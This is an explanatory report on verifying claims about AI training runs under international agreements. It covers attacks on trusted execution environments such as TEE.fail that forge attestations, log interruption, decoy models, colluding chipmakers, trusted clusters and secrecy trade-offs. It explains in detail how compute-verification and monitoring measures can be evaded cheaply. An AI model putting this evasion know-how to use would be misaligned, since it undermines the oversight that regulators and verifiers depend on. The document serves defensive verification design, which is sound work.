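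Intel and AMD processors encrypt a protected machine's memory, but on current servers the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. An attacker can use this pattern to recover secret keys. Using this pattern, Chuang and colleagues obtained signing keys behind the attestations of TDX and of SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects a single program instead of a virtual machine, from fully updated Intel machines with the highest trust rating.

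Anyone who holds such a key can sign any report on any computer, even one without a TEE. According to *Physical integrity*, the attack took about 15 minutes, and one forged report passed at the highest rating even though its measurements were nonsense.

The attack also defeats GPU attestation without breaking into a GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and the check passed even though their GPU jobs ran unprotected. Only the processor's signature links GPU reports to a particular machine, so a Prover with a stolen key can pair any GPU reports with any machine.

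The hypothetical developer could therefore train on pirated novels on unprotected machines and sign a proof of training that contains the hash of the licensed text. The Verifier would find a valid signature, approved measurements and its own random number. The developer could also sign records that disguise secret training on its other machines as customer work. At $30,000 each, the 4,096 accelerators cost about $123 million, and the equipment for the forgery would cost less than 0.001% of that.

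Some evidence survives this attack. Each GPU signs with its own key, which the attacker doesn't have, so 4,096 reports with fresh random numbers still show that 4,096 genuine GPUs are switched on somewhere, though they no longer show that those GPUs did the training. Recomputation doesn't depend on the stolen key either. If the Verifier reruns a segment with the licensed text, the result won't match a checkpoint trained on the novels.

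Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from ordinary encryption software inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. They did not extract AMD's own attestation key there. The result still matters to a Verifier because Laminator's faster option also signs statements with a key created inside the TEE. An attacker who copied that key could forge the statements without attacking the attestation system.

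SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that two related attacks, published shortly before TEE.fail, work only on older DDR4 memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, also cost under $1,000 and took less than 45 minutes to extract a key that could forge SGX reports. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, lets the attacker both read and alter protected memory, using a module that KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros.

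### What the manufacturers say they protect against

Intel's short security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says the attack does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In its earlier reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel wrote that its memory encryption offers limited secrecy, and no protection against alteration or replay, when the attacker has physical access. It did not plan to list those two attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws, and it advised anyone who relies on a machine to understand how well it is physically protected.

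AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also states that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigations.

Nvidia's position is less clear. SecurityWeek mentions advisories from Intel and AMD but none from Nvidia. In the white paper that Nvidia updated two months before the disclosure, Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic" physical attacks in the scope but exclude "sophisticated" ones. One of their stated goals is to prevent interposers on memory connections from leaking data or code, and the TEE.fail device is an interposer that leaks data this way. However, they say that data in the host's memory depends on the processor maker's protection, so Nvidia's goal depends on a safeguard that Intel and AMD do not claim to offer. A Verifier should go by the narrowest of the three companies' statements, because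 the joined report is only as reliable as its weakest component.

The connection between processor and GPU is better protected than the processor's memory. Its encryption changes with every message, so identical messages look different to an observer, and the receiver rejects altered or repeated messages. Intel's older SGX for personal computers also protected memory more strongly, but according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel dropped this protection to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

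Intel has indicated that no update can change how existing processors encrypt memory, so the affected machines will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use. Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to stay possible for the foreseeable future. They did not test the processors Nvidia makes for its Vera Rubin racks.

### Why one stolen key matters more than one broken machine

If a Prover tampers with one server, the Verifier gets false records from that server. If the Prover copies the server's key, it can sign records for machines that do not exist. The damage is worst when many machines rely on the same key. The Secret blockchain network, which runs private contracts and has a market value of about $57 million, gives all its participating machines the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one machine and used it to obtain the master key, which let them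 read the whole network's confidential data.

The coordinator that signs for all 512 machines in the declared run has a similar role. A Prover with the coordinator's key could sign a false summary of the whole run, so the Verifier has good reason to collect the 512 separate statements as well.

Key theft is also much harder to catch by random inspection than a large training run is. Shavit's inspectors needed to check only 56 chips out of 100,000, because a large run leaves snapshots on thousands of them. But a developer needs to open only one server to steal a key. If the 100,000 chips are in 12,500 eight-GPU servers, inspectors would need to examine 11,250 servers for a 90% chance of including the one that was opened.

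A list of approved processors helps here. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept reports only from particular processors that they know to be in secure places. If the Verifier accepts one report from each of 512 listed machines, a single stolen key can stand in for only one of them, and the developer has to steal 512:

- 512 × 15 minutes = 128 hours, or 16 working days for one technician
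- 512 ÷ 12,500 servers ≈ 4.1% of the developer's servers opened
- 4.1% is also the share of chips that took part in the declared run, so 56 inspections again give a 90% chance, this time of including an opened server

The work is still cheap, even if fitting and removing the device makes each theft take several times as long. But the developer must now involve more people and open hundreds of servers, and an inspector who checks a small sample is likely to pick one of them. Whether the inspector would notice anything is discussed below.

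### Withdrawing keys and tying them to a place

Revoking a leaked key's certificate works well if the victim reports the theft. Here the thief owns the machine and has every reason to hide the theft, so the Verifier can't count on the manufacturer to learn of it.

After a revocation, the Verifier still has to decide which old statements to believe. It can't rely on the dates in them, because a thief can put any date on a forgery. If the Verifier received a hash of each hourly statement as the machines produced it, it at least knows that the statement existed by then. If inspectors find a server's seals intact on day 30 and broken on day 71, its first 720 hourly statements are still credible, but the remaining 984 need other support, such as recomputation.

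Certificates that expire after a day or a week would limit how long a stolen key is useful, but only if the thief cannot renew them. TEE.fail extracted a key that could certify new attestation keys, so putting short expiry dates on those keys would have made no difference. Renewal would have to depend on something the Prover cannot fake with a stolen key, such as an inspector's visit.

Intel's proposed Platform Ownership Endorsement records who is responsible for a machine by having the operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. A factory reset gives the processor a new identifier and invalidates endorsements of the old one. *Physical integrity* reports that Intel had published the specification but not the tools to use it, and that AMD had announced no equivalent. In a separate scheme, Proof of Cloud, people confirm in person that a given provider controls a given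 processor, but the scheme's register of hardware can't yet be searched.

Both schemes are for customers who fear that their rented cloud server is actually on an attacker's premises. If the Prover is the cloud company, its own endorsement is very weak evidence, so the Verifier would need inspectors to endorse the machines instead. The Prover may already have extracted the key from any server it has had unsupervised access to. The inspectors should therefore seal each server, reset it so that it gets a new identity, record that identity, and only then let the run begin.

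According to the same forum post, every blockchain network that was affected by these attacks and published a response either already restricted who could join or started to do so, rather than admitting anyone with a valid attestation.

### Whether tampering leaves traces

Shavit relies on inspectors to catch tampering, arguing that an owner can change what a chip reports only by physically interfering with the chip, and that an inspector can see such interference.

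This is reasonable for a key inside a GPU, because opening the package would probably destroy the chip, and an inspector would find the GPU damaged or missing. A rich Prover could still sacrifice a hundred GPUs, at a cost of about $3 million, and a company with 100,000 could pass them off as ordinary failures. The Verifier should therefore collect and examine failed GPUs, not just cross them off the register.

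The argument fails for TEE.fail because the interposer attaches to the memory connection and leaves the processor intact, with the same serial number. The attack doesn't involve the GPUs, so an inspector who checks only accelerators would miss it. SecurityWeek reports that the attack involves soldering the interposer to a memory module. This might leave marks, but memory modules are standard parts that a technician can replace in minutes.

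Inspection would work against this attack only if tamper-evident seals enclosed the processor and its memory as well as the accelerator, and were in place before the Prover was ever alone with the machine. Petrie and Aarne's proposed enclosure surrounds the accelerator and its guarantee processor, so it would have to be larger if the evidence also depends on a processor's TEE. Memory modules and other parts fail, and every repair breaks a seal. An inspector would have to attend each repair, or the server would lose its approved status until someone resealed and reset it.

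Changes to the memory encryption would help with only some of the attacks. Intel says an optional mode on its recent server processors, which detects alterations to memory, gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode would not detect WireTap and TEE.fail, which read the memory traffic without altering it. Stopping them would take new processors that produce a different result each time they encrypt the same data, across a terabyte or more of memory. Chuang and colleagues say this needs further research.

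TEE.fail strengthens the case for having accelerators keep their own logs. A weight snapshot that a GPU hashes and signs with its own key does not depend on the processor's memory. To forge these logs, the developer would have to attack the accelerators themselves, where the argument about traces is strongest.

People who know about an attack can also reveal it. *Physical integrity* points out that an attack like TEE.fail in a large cloud company's data centre would involve a chain of such people. A cheating developer faces the same risk, especially if it has to open 512 servers. The risk is lower for a state that can give the work to a small, loyal team.

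### Gaps in Nvidia's protection

An administrator who never opens a server can still control everything on it outside the protected virtual machine. Gu and colleagues examined how much such a person could see or change as data moved between the processor and an H100. Their main findings concern the parts of the traffic that Nvidia leaves unencrypted:

- **Commands to the GPU's control processor.** The contents are encrypted, but most of the information about the queue of commands is not. An attacker can follow what the GPU is asked to do, and might change the order of commands, repeat some or leave some out. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting this information too.
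- **Timing of memory transfers.** Large transfers take noticeably longer than small ones, which could reveal their size. The suggested remedy is to make all of them take the same time or to add random delays.
- **Progress signals.** Signals that report when a task has finished are unprotected on some channels, including the one that wipes GPU memory.
- **Readable registers.** Nvidia doesn't document the purpose of the 1,042 register positions that return a value even in confidential computing mode, and Gu and colleagues ask it to do so.

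They could not assess the route that training programs mostly use, because much of that software is closed-source. They reported all their findings to Nvidia's security team.

None of this amounts to a forged report or a stolen key. The leaks are mainly a problem for a hospital that wants to keep its patients' data private. The order of commands matters more to a Verifier, because an honest training program could in principle sign for work that the host had disrupted. But Gu and colleagues did not show that this could be used to change what a model learns, and a host that skips or repeats control commands seems more likely to crash the job. They tested one GPU with two driver versions, so later versions may behave differently.

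### Flawed software below the measured program

A Prover that finds a flaw in the processor's security firmware may not need an interposer. Gu and colleagues cite 12 studies from 2022 to 2026 that describe flaws in SEV-SNP or TDX. A Prover that uses such a flaw to take over the confidential virtual machine can give the GPU any instructions while the GPU's own attestation stays valid. The attack mostly requires expert time, and much less of it once researchers have published the flaw.

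Manufacturers can fix many of these flaws with updates, and the Verifier should then raise the oldest version it accepts. This protects future runs, but not runs that finished before a flaw became known, because the Prover may have discovered it first. A flaw discovered in the autumn could make much of the signed evidence from a 71-day training run that spring unreliable. The Prover should therefore keep its training transcripts and checkpoints for later recomputation, even if every signature is valid today.

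A host can also attack a virtual machine through the tables it passes at start-up to describe the hardware. These tables can contain small programs, which the operating system inside the protected machine runs with access to all its memory. BadAML, an attack that researchers published in 2025, uses these programs and could let the Prover alter the training program after the processor has measured it. The attack requires control of the host's software but no physical access. *Physical integrity* reports that the security company Edgeless Systems reproduced it on a machine with SEV-SNP. TDX can include the tables in its measurements if the operator configures it correctly, and a Verifier should insist on this and on reference values for the tables.

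### A chipmaker that helps the Prover

Every certificate traces back to a manufacturer, so a chipmaker can forge evidence without attacking anything. A processor maker could sign reports for machines that don't exist, which would have the same effect as stealing the keys from all its real ones. A GPU maker could certify accelerators it never built, which would make the count of 4,096 chips worthless as evidence, even though TEE.fail doesn't undermine that count. The GPU maker could also sign firmware with a back door.

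The forger mainly needs the company's consent or a way to pressure it. *Physical integrity* notes that the US government issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These are demands for records, and recipients may not reveal that they received one. The post suggests that such a letter could force Intel or AMD to hand over the keys of individual processors, if they keep copies, but calls this speculation. It is doubtful that a demand for records would cover signing keys. But governments have other ways to pressure companies in their territory, and a Verifier in a rival country will probably assume the worst.

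Requiring signatures from several manufacturers helps a little. If Intel vouches for the processor and Nvidia for the GPUs, a colluding Intel cannot invent GPUs, but it can sign a false dataset hash, which Nvidia's signature would not correct. The Verifier could also compare the Prover's firmware with that of other customers. A version that runs only in the Prover's building would be suspicious, although a manufacturer could avoid this by giving every customer the back door.

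Recomputation on chips from a different maker is a better check, because the forger would need correct results as well as a valid signature. If several independent operators repeat the same segment, one honest operator is enough to reveal a mismatch. But each operator must see the data and weights, or hold them on a machine it controls, which a developer will want to avoid.

### Altered parts in the supply chain

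A server contains memory modules, circuit boards, power supplies and network cards from many companies. Someone who alters one of these parts before delivery could have access to the server from its first day. The attacker needs a helper at a factory, distributor or repair shop. None of the studies of memory attacks gives a price for this kind of tampering, but the devices they describe cost so little that access to the supply chain would probably be the main expense.

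Seals can show that nobody has replaced a part since the inspector applied them, but not whether the part had already been altered. The Verifier could ask the Prover to build its servers from parts that inspectors pick at random from ordinary stock, and could take some of them apart to check. With 12,500 servers, this is much easier for memory modules than for processors, because few laboratories can check a processor's internal structure.

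Shavit wants his framework to withstand supply-chain attacks by government hackers, and current chips fall well short. The Trustless TEE Initiative, a research programme, aims to develop chips with a published design that inspectors can compare with the finished silicon without destroying it. It also has a four-year project to develop chips that regenerate their signing key from tiny variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy these variations.

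### False input to an honest log

A Prover may not have to forge anything. In the earlier examples, it disguised pirated novels as search results or declared more hours than a job needed. Every key, chip and log entry was genuine, but the Prover had supplied false information.

A richer developer could also train a decoy model for the Verifier. It trains one model on licensed text with full attestation, secretly trains a second on the novels, and serves the second to customers under the first one's name. The signed proof of training is true, but it describes a model that nobody uses. This takes another 10^25 operations and enough unmonitored accelerators to run them. Customers who receive the weights can detect the swap by comparing their hash with the attested one. When customers can only send questions over the internet, the weights must be checked on the machines that answer, for example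 with signed statements or proofs of inference. An account of all chip-hours may also expose the secret run.

Finally, the Prover can interrupt the log. Neither Nvidia nor the processor makers promise that a protected machine will stay available, and its owner can switch it off at any time, then blame the gap in the log on a failed power supply. The invented developer reported 3.7 million chip-hours of repairs and idle time. At the usual speed, those hours are enough for 5.3×10^24 operations, about half the declared run. If some of those machines were really training with the log disconnected, the records alone would not show it. The Verifier could check for invoices and replaced parts that match the reported repairs, and put a power meter on the circuits of machines that are supposedly off. Idle and busy accelerators are easy to tell apart by their power use, so the Verifier would not need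 to identify the type of work.

The following table sorts these attacks by the least capable adversary likely to manage them.

| Attack | Adversary able to mount it | Claims it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| False or mislabelled input to an honest log | A careless company by accident; any company on purpose | Origin; also quantity and absence if the hours are wrong |
| Interrupting the log and blaming faults | Any company that runs its own machines | Quantity and absence |
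| Staging an attested run and serving another model | A rich company with unmonitored chips | Origin of the model in use; absence |
| Flawed firmware or unmeasured start-up tables | A company with skilled security engineers | Origin; absence if it relies on the signed job records |
| Disrupting unprotected GPU commands | A company with skilled security engineers; nobody has shown a false training record | Possibly origin |
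| Stealing a processor's key (TEE.fail, WireTap) or altering its memory (Battering RAM) | A company with a technician and up to about $1,000 of equipment | Origin; absence if it relies on the signed job records; quantity in part, since GPU reports still count the chips |
| Extracting a key from inside a GPU | Probably only a state or a specialised laboratory | Quantity; also origin and absence where the GPU signs the log |
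| Altered parts in the supply chain | A state, or a company with help from a supplier | Origin and absence; quantity if the part exposes GPU keys |
| A colluding or coerced chipmaker | A state, or a chipmaker that is itself the Prover | Origin, quantity and absence |

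## Keeping secrets and agreeing on whom to trust

Recomputation works even against a Prover with a stolen signing key, but it requires the developer's weights, data and training code, which a competitor or a foreign government would like to have. The developer will therefore want to reveal as little as possible, and both sides will want to know who made the machines that handle these files.

### What a developer could lose

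The most obvious risk is that someone copies the finished weights. Anyone with the 400-gigabyte file can run the model without first training it for 71 days on 4,096 accelerators. The training data may include customers' records or text that the developer licensed on condition of secrecy. Training methods are the hardest to protect, because an inspector could memorise an important setting or a clever change to the code.

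When a run started and how many chips it uses are also valuable information, because a rival can use them to guess when the next model will appear. Baker and colleagues consider a list of the data centres a company owns less sensitive than a record of what it ran there. An enemy could use the list to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

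Governments have more to hide than companies do. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and records of how busy the chips were. These could reveal how quickly the country can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites are used for military work.

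### What the Verifier learns from each arrangement

A Verifier that receives only hashes can't recover the files from them directly, but it can guess a file's contents and check whether the hash matches. Suppose a settings file has ten entries in a known format, each with 20 plausible values. A computer that tries a billion hashes a second can test all 10^13 or so possible files in under three hours. To prevent this, the Prover can add a long secret random number to the file before hashing it, and reveal the number only where the file is examined.

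The random number doesn't hide how many hashes there are or when they arrive. From hourly statements by 512 machines, the Verifier can see when the run began, when it stopped for repairs and roughly how much computation it used. A developer must reveal this to support a claim of quantity, but one that only wants to prove origin may prefer to hand over the statements after releasing the model.

Hashes alone don't show whether the data are acceptable, but a TEE can test the data and give a yes-or-no answer. Both sides first read the test program, then send it their encrypted files, which only that program on that hardware can open. The TEE signs the result. An article in Lawfare describes a demonstration of this approach by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The article points out that a program can be designed to delete everything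 it doesn't need, whereas a human inspector can't promise to forget what they have seen.

The Verifier may also have secrets, such as the questions in a test for dangerous capabilities. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. A TEE can hide the questions from the developer, but the developer then has to worry that they are designed to extract its own secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreed program could let the test run the model without reading individual weights, and release only a very short result.

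Deciding where to put the machine is difficult because TEE.fail, the memory attack described above, works for anyone with physical access. A developer that hosts the machine can forge the answer, and a Verifier that hosts it can forge the attestation that persuades the developer to send the key for its weights. A TEE therefore protects both sides only if neither ever has unsupervised physical access to it.

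### A trusted cluster, step by step

With a trusted cluster, the two sides rely on guards, walls and each other's presence as well as on the chips. The cluster can examine the full weights, data and code, while the Verifier receives only the result. Shavit and Baker and colleagues describe slightly different versions, which fit together as follows:

1. The Verifier supplies, secures and operates the computers, so that it can believe their results. The Prover controls the room around them. It blocks outside connections, shields the room against radio signals, watches the operators' screens and searches people as they leave. If both sides trust the same third party, that party could run the cluster instead.
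2. The Verifier, which already has the Prover's hashes of the training transcript, chooses the segments and samples of data to examine.
3. The Prover loads the matching files. The connection lets large amounts of material in but almost nothing out.
4. The cluster hashes each file and compares the result with the earlier hash. This stops the Prover from preparing new files once it knows the choice.
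5. The cluster reruns each segment and compares the outcome with the next checkpoint, and with any weight snapshot that an accelerator logged there.
6. Agreed programs check the rules. They might search the data for pirated novels, add up the computation or test what the model can do.
7. Only "passed" or "failed" leaves the room. A failure leads to an investigation.
8. The operators switch the machines off. Shavit's cluster has no permanent storage, so this clears the files from memory. The Prover could also remove and destroy any small chips that keep data without power, such as those that hold firmware.

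For one ten-minute segment of the declared run, the two checkpoints take up 4.8 terabytes and the data about 3 gigabytes, which a 100-gigabit connection can load in under seven minutes. Rerunning the segment takes about 82 minutes on 512 accelerators. If the Verifier examines 295 segments and gets a one-bit answer for each, it receives 295 bits, or 37 bytes, compared with the 3.2 trillion bits in the finished weights.

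Even a one-bit answer can reveal a secret if the question is "Does the developer use this method?", so the Prover should approve the kinds of question as well as the length of the answers. It should also require answers to be released at fixed times, because a dishonest operator could encode information in their timing.

Programs that both sides have agreed on have to anticipate every form of cheating. Human auditors can look into anything odd, but they remember what they see and could leak it. Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating volunteer auditors to limit this risk. They also consider AI agents, which could investigate as people do and then have their memories wiped. Both sides would have to trust the agent, and it's unclear when agents will be reliable enough.

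### Building a cluster that both sides accept

A cluster of 512 accelerators at $30,000 each costs about $15 million, not counting the rest of the machines. This is much less than the cost of the developer's fleet. However, the cluster also has to handle the largest models, and ideally it uses the same type of chip as the original run to keep rounding differences small. Shavit suggests a separate cluster for each type of chip. Some Verifiers may be unable to buy the right chips, since the United States restricts exports of high-end accelerators to over a dozen countries.

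Using the Prover's type of chip creates another risk if the Prover's government has influence over the chip's maker. A hidden function in the chip could recognise a forged segment and return the expected weights. Baker and colleagues suggest having the Prover convert its code to run on the Verifier's own hardware, which would limit how far a doctored chip's results could depart from normal. Software could also imitate the chip, but one expert told the researchers that this costs around 10,000 times as much as running the chip, so it would only work for tiny tests.

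The Prover, here the AI developer, worries that the chip could contain a hidden transmitter or memory. It can prevent leaks without understanding the whole chip, because it controls what leaves the room where the chip is kept. A bribed guard could still let something out, but the developer already faces that risk in its own data centres.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". They rate such a data centre as moderately feasible and expect it to take one to six years. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a mutually verified data centre and hardware for a few narrow purposes might be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

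Current projects are small. In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Lucid Computing plans a demonstration with 16 H100s, on which outsiders would try to defeat its monitoring devices. The company acknowledges that nobody has solved how to scale up from two servers to 100,000 accelerators. The secure room itself has a more mature precedent in the US Census Bureau's guarded data centres, where researchers can study confidential records. Shavit thinks similar sites would help ordinary AI auditors even without an international agreement.

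### The chip maker as a trusted party

Signed evidence from an accelerator depends on its maker's key, so it is of little use to a state that distrusts the maker. China showed such distrust in July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the suspected back doors and provide documents. It cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that American AI experts considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature.

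Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that built-in shutdown functions would be dangerous because hackers could exploit them. The regulator's announcement contained no technical evidence, and Nvidia offered nothing outsiders could test, since the full design is secret.

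Nvidia's signature may convince an American inspector in a Chinese data centre, but a Chinese inspector in an American one would suspect that the US government had pressured Nvidia. The positions would be reversed with Huawei's accelerators.

Some verification proposals would deliberately add functions like those the regulator suspected. For example, chips would restrict themselves until the Verifier confirms that it has received their certificates. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version, in which a known group of the Prover's own chips gives the confirmations and the Verifier only watches. The Verifier would then notice any undeclared chips that were running, but could not switch off another country's computers.

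They also suggest taking the power to approve firmware away from an untrusted maker. The Verifier could revoke the maker's approval key and replace it with its own, and the two sides could produce the reference values together by simulating a correct start-up. This would stop the maker from signing a back door into later firmware, but it would not remove one already built into the circuits.

### Open designs for the root of trust

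Publishing the design of the root of trust lets others rely less on its maker. OpenTitan, a project started by Google, publishes a complete design for a security chip. Caliptra, from the Open Compute Project, is a block that designers build into a larger processor to measure and attest to its firmware. According to Shavit, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to integrate Caliptra.

Anyone can search an open design for back doors and try to break it. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed described a laboratory that does about 90% of its attack testing on open hardware because it is easier to study. Open designs can still be broken, though. The same expert said that security researchers had defeated every dedicated security module they had obtained.

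The published files also can't prove what is inside a finished chip, because the factory may have altered the design. Baker and colleagues warn that the root of trust could be a decoy that is present on the chip but doesn't control it. The surrounding circuits might bypass it, or the maker might have kept copies of the secret keys. Attestation doesn't rule out these problems, because malicious firmware could send a false report about itself.

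To check a finished chip, a laboratory can remove its layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If 4,096 of the developer's 100,000 accelerators had altered circuits, a random sample of 56 would again have a 90% chance of including one. At $30,000 each, the destroyed chips would cost about $1.7 million.

The laboratory must then compare the pictures with the published design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. The software that turns a design into a layout can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and it may produce a slightly different layout each time. Inspectors could save work by examining only the security block, but they would then have to verify separately that the block controls the rest of the chip.

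### Devices that each side builds for itself

If neither side will accept the other's chips, each can use its own. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that the Prover and the Verifier each supply computers for the reruns and compare the results. Network taps, like those in the traffic-fingerprinting design, record the evidence, and the reruns take place on machines with no outside connection.

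The MIRI paper separates the fast, complicated chips that do the reruns from small, simple devices that hash files, compare results and control outgoing messages. A team can inspect a simple device much more thoroughly than one of the fast chips. Each side has to trust only the devices that protect its own interests, so the Prover might build the device that limits outgoing messages, while the Verifier builds the one that hashes the evidence.

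The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* explains how the devices could exchange data without an electrical connection. One side sends light pulses from an LED and the other receives them with a sensor. As in the fingerprinting design, an optical splitter gives both sides the same data. The splitter contains no electronics, so no one can hide a program in it that changes the signal.

This looks more promising for rival states than a single chip that both must trust. It still requires physical inspections to confirm that no other connection exists, and it doesn't help find data centres that the Verifier doesn't know about. The Prover's files must also enter the Verifier's machines, so the Prover needs the same control over the room as in a trusted cluster.

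### Whether better assurance exposes more secrets

War on the Rocks argues that progress in one part of verification can make another part harder. More detailed monitoring exposes more secrets, but trying to hide them leaves more doubt about compliance. Better AI helps analysts find forbidden training, but it also helps them infer secrets from harmless records. For example, they could combine a series of attestations with satellite pictures, job advertisements and publications to work out a laboratory's schedule. They could also store the records and reanalyse them years later with better tools.

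The War on the Rocks article cites the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. The article treats the two numbers as political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept, and holds that better instruments wouldn't have settled the disagreement.

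The article proposes "filterability", which means separating the evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected side check what the inspectors have collected, kept and passed on. Whether this can work against a state is still conjecture, according to the article. In the account of chip-hours, for example, the Verifier needs the developer's figure of 3.7 million hours for repairs and idle time to calculate the unexplained remainder, but a country's repair records also reveal how reliable its computing is. A trusted cluster could do the calculation and release only whether the remainder was below 1.6%, but the Verifier would still need outside evidence that the reported hours were accurate.

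If the leading country expects a lasting advantage from its lead, it has little reason to accept monitoring, even with its secrets fully protected.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, are more hopeful about cooperation. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published in November, they think verification could let the two countries make safety commitments with more confidence, and they describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They also want research that both countries can trust. This would help where openness alone does not, since a Chinese engineer has more reason to trust a device she helped to test. But they say that some methods are more mature than others, and that workable arrangements need more testing and the involvement of governments and industry.

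Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, so a failure in one need not ruin the system. The layers that rely on people work best when many people know about a project. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper listed 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper listed 1,254, though automation may reduce the number of people who know enough to report a violation.

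Adding layers also creates more ways for secrets to leak. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to agreed questions and do the technical analysis in TEEs or trusted clusters. These precautions address part of the objection in War on the Rocks, but they protect the contents of a training run better than its size and timing.

Baker and colleagues say that confidence in the technical layers depends on progress on a list of research problems rather than on a date. They propose pilot projects first, then test attacks by the best available experts, and only then large-scale manufacture. They counted only $4.1 million in 2024 for research on guarantee processors and expected another $2–10 million for chip-based methods in 2025.

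Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom chips good enough for verification to take six to ten years. Scher and Thiergart think governments that need an agreement sooner could often make up for the missing technology with access, for example by allowing inspectors inside data centres. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could also start early. But relying more on people who see the work directly means each side has to entrust more secrets to them.
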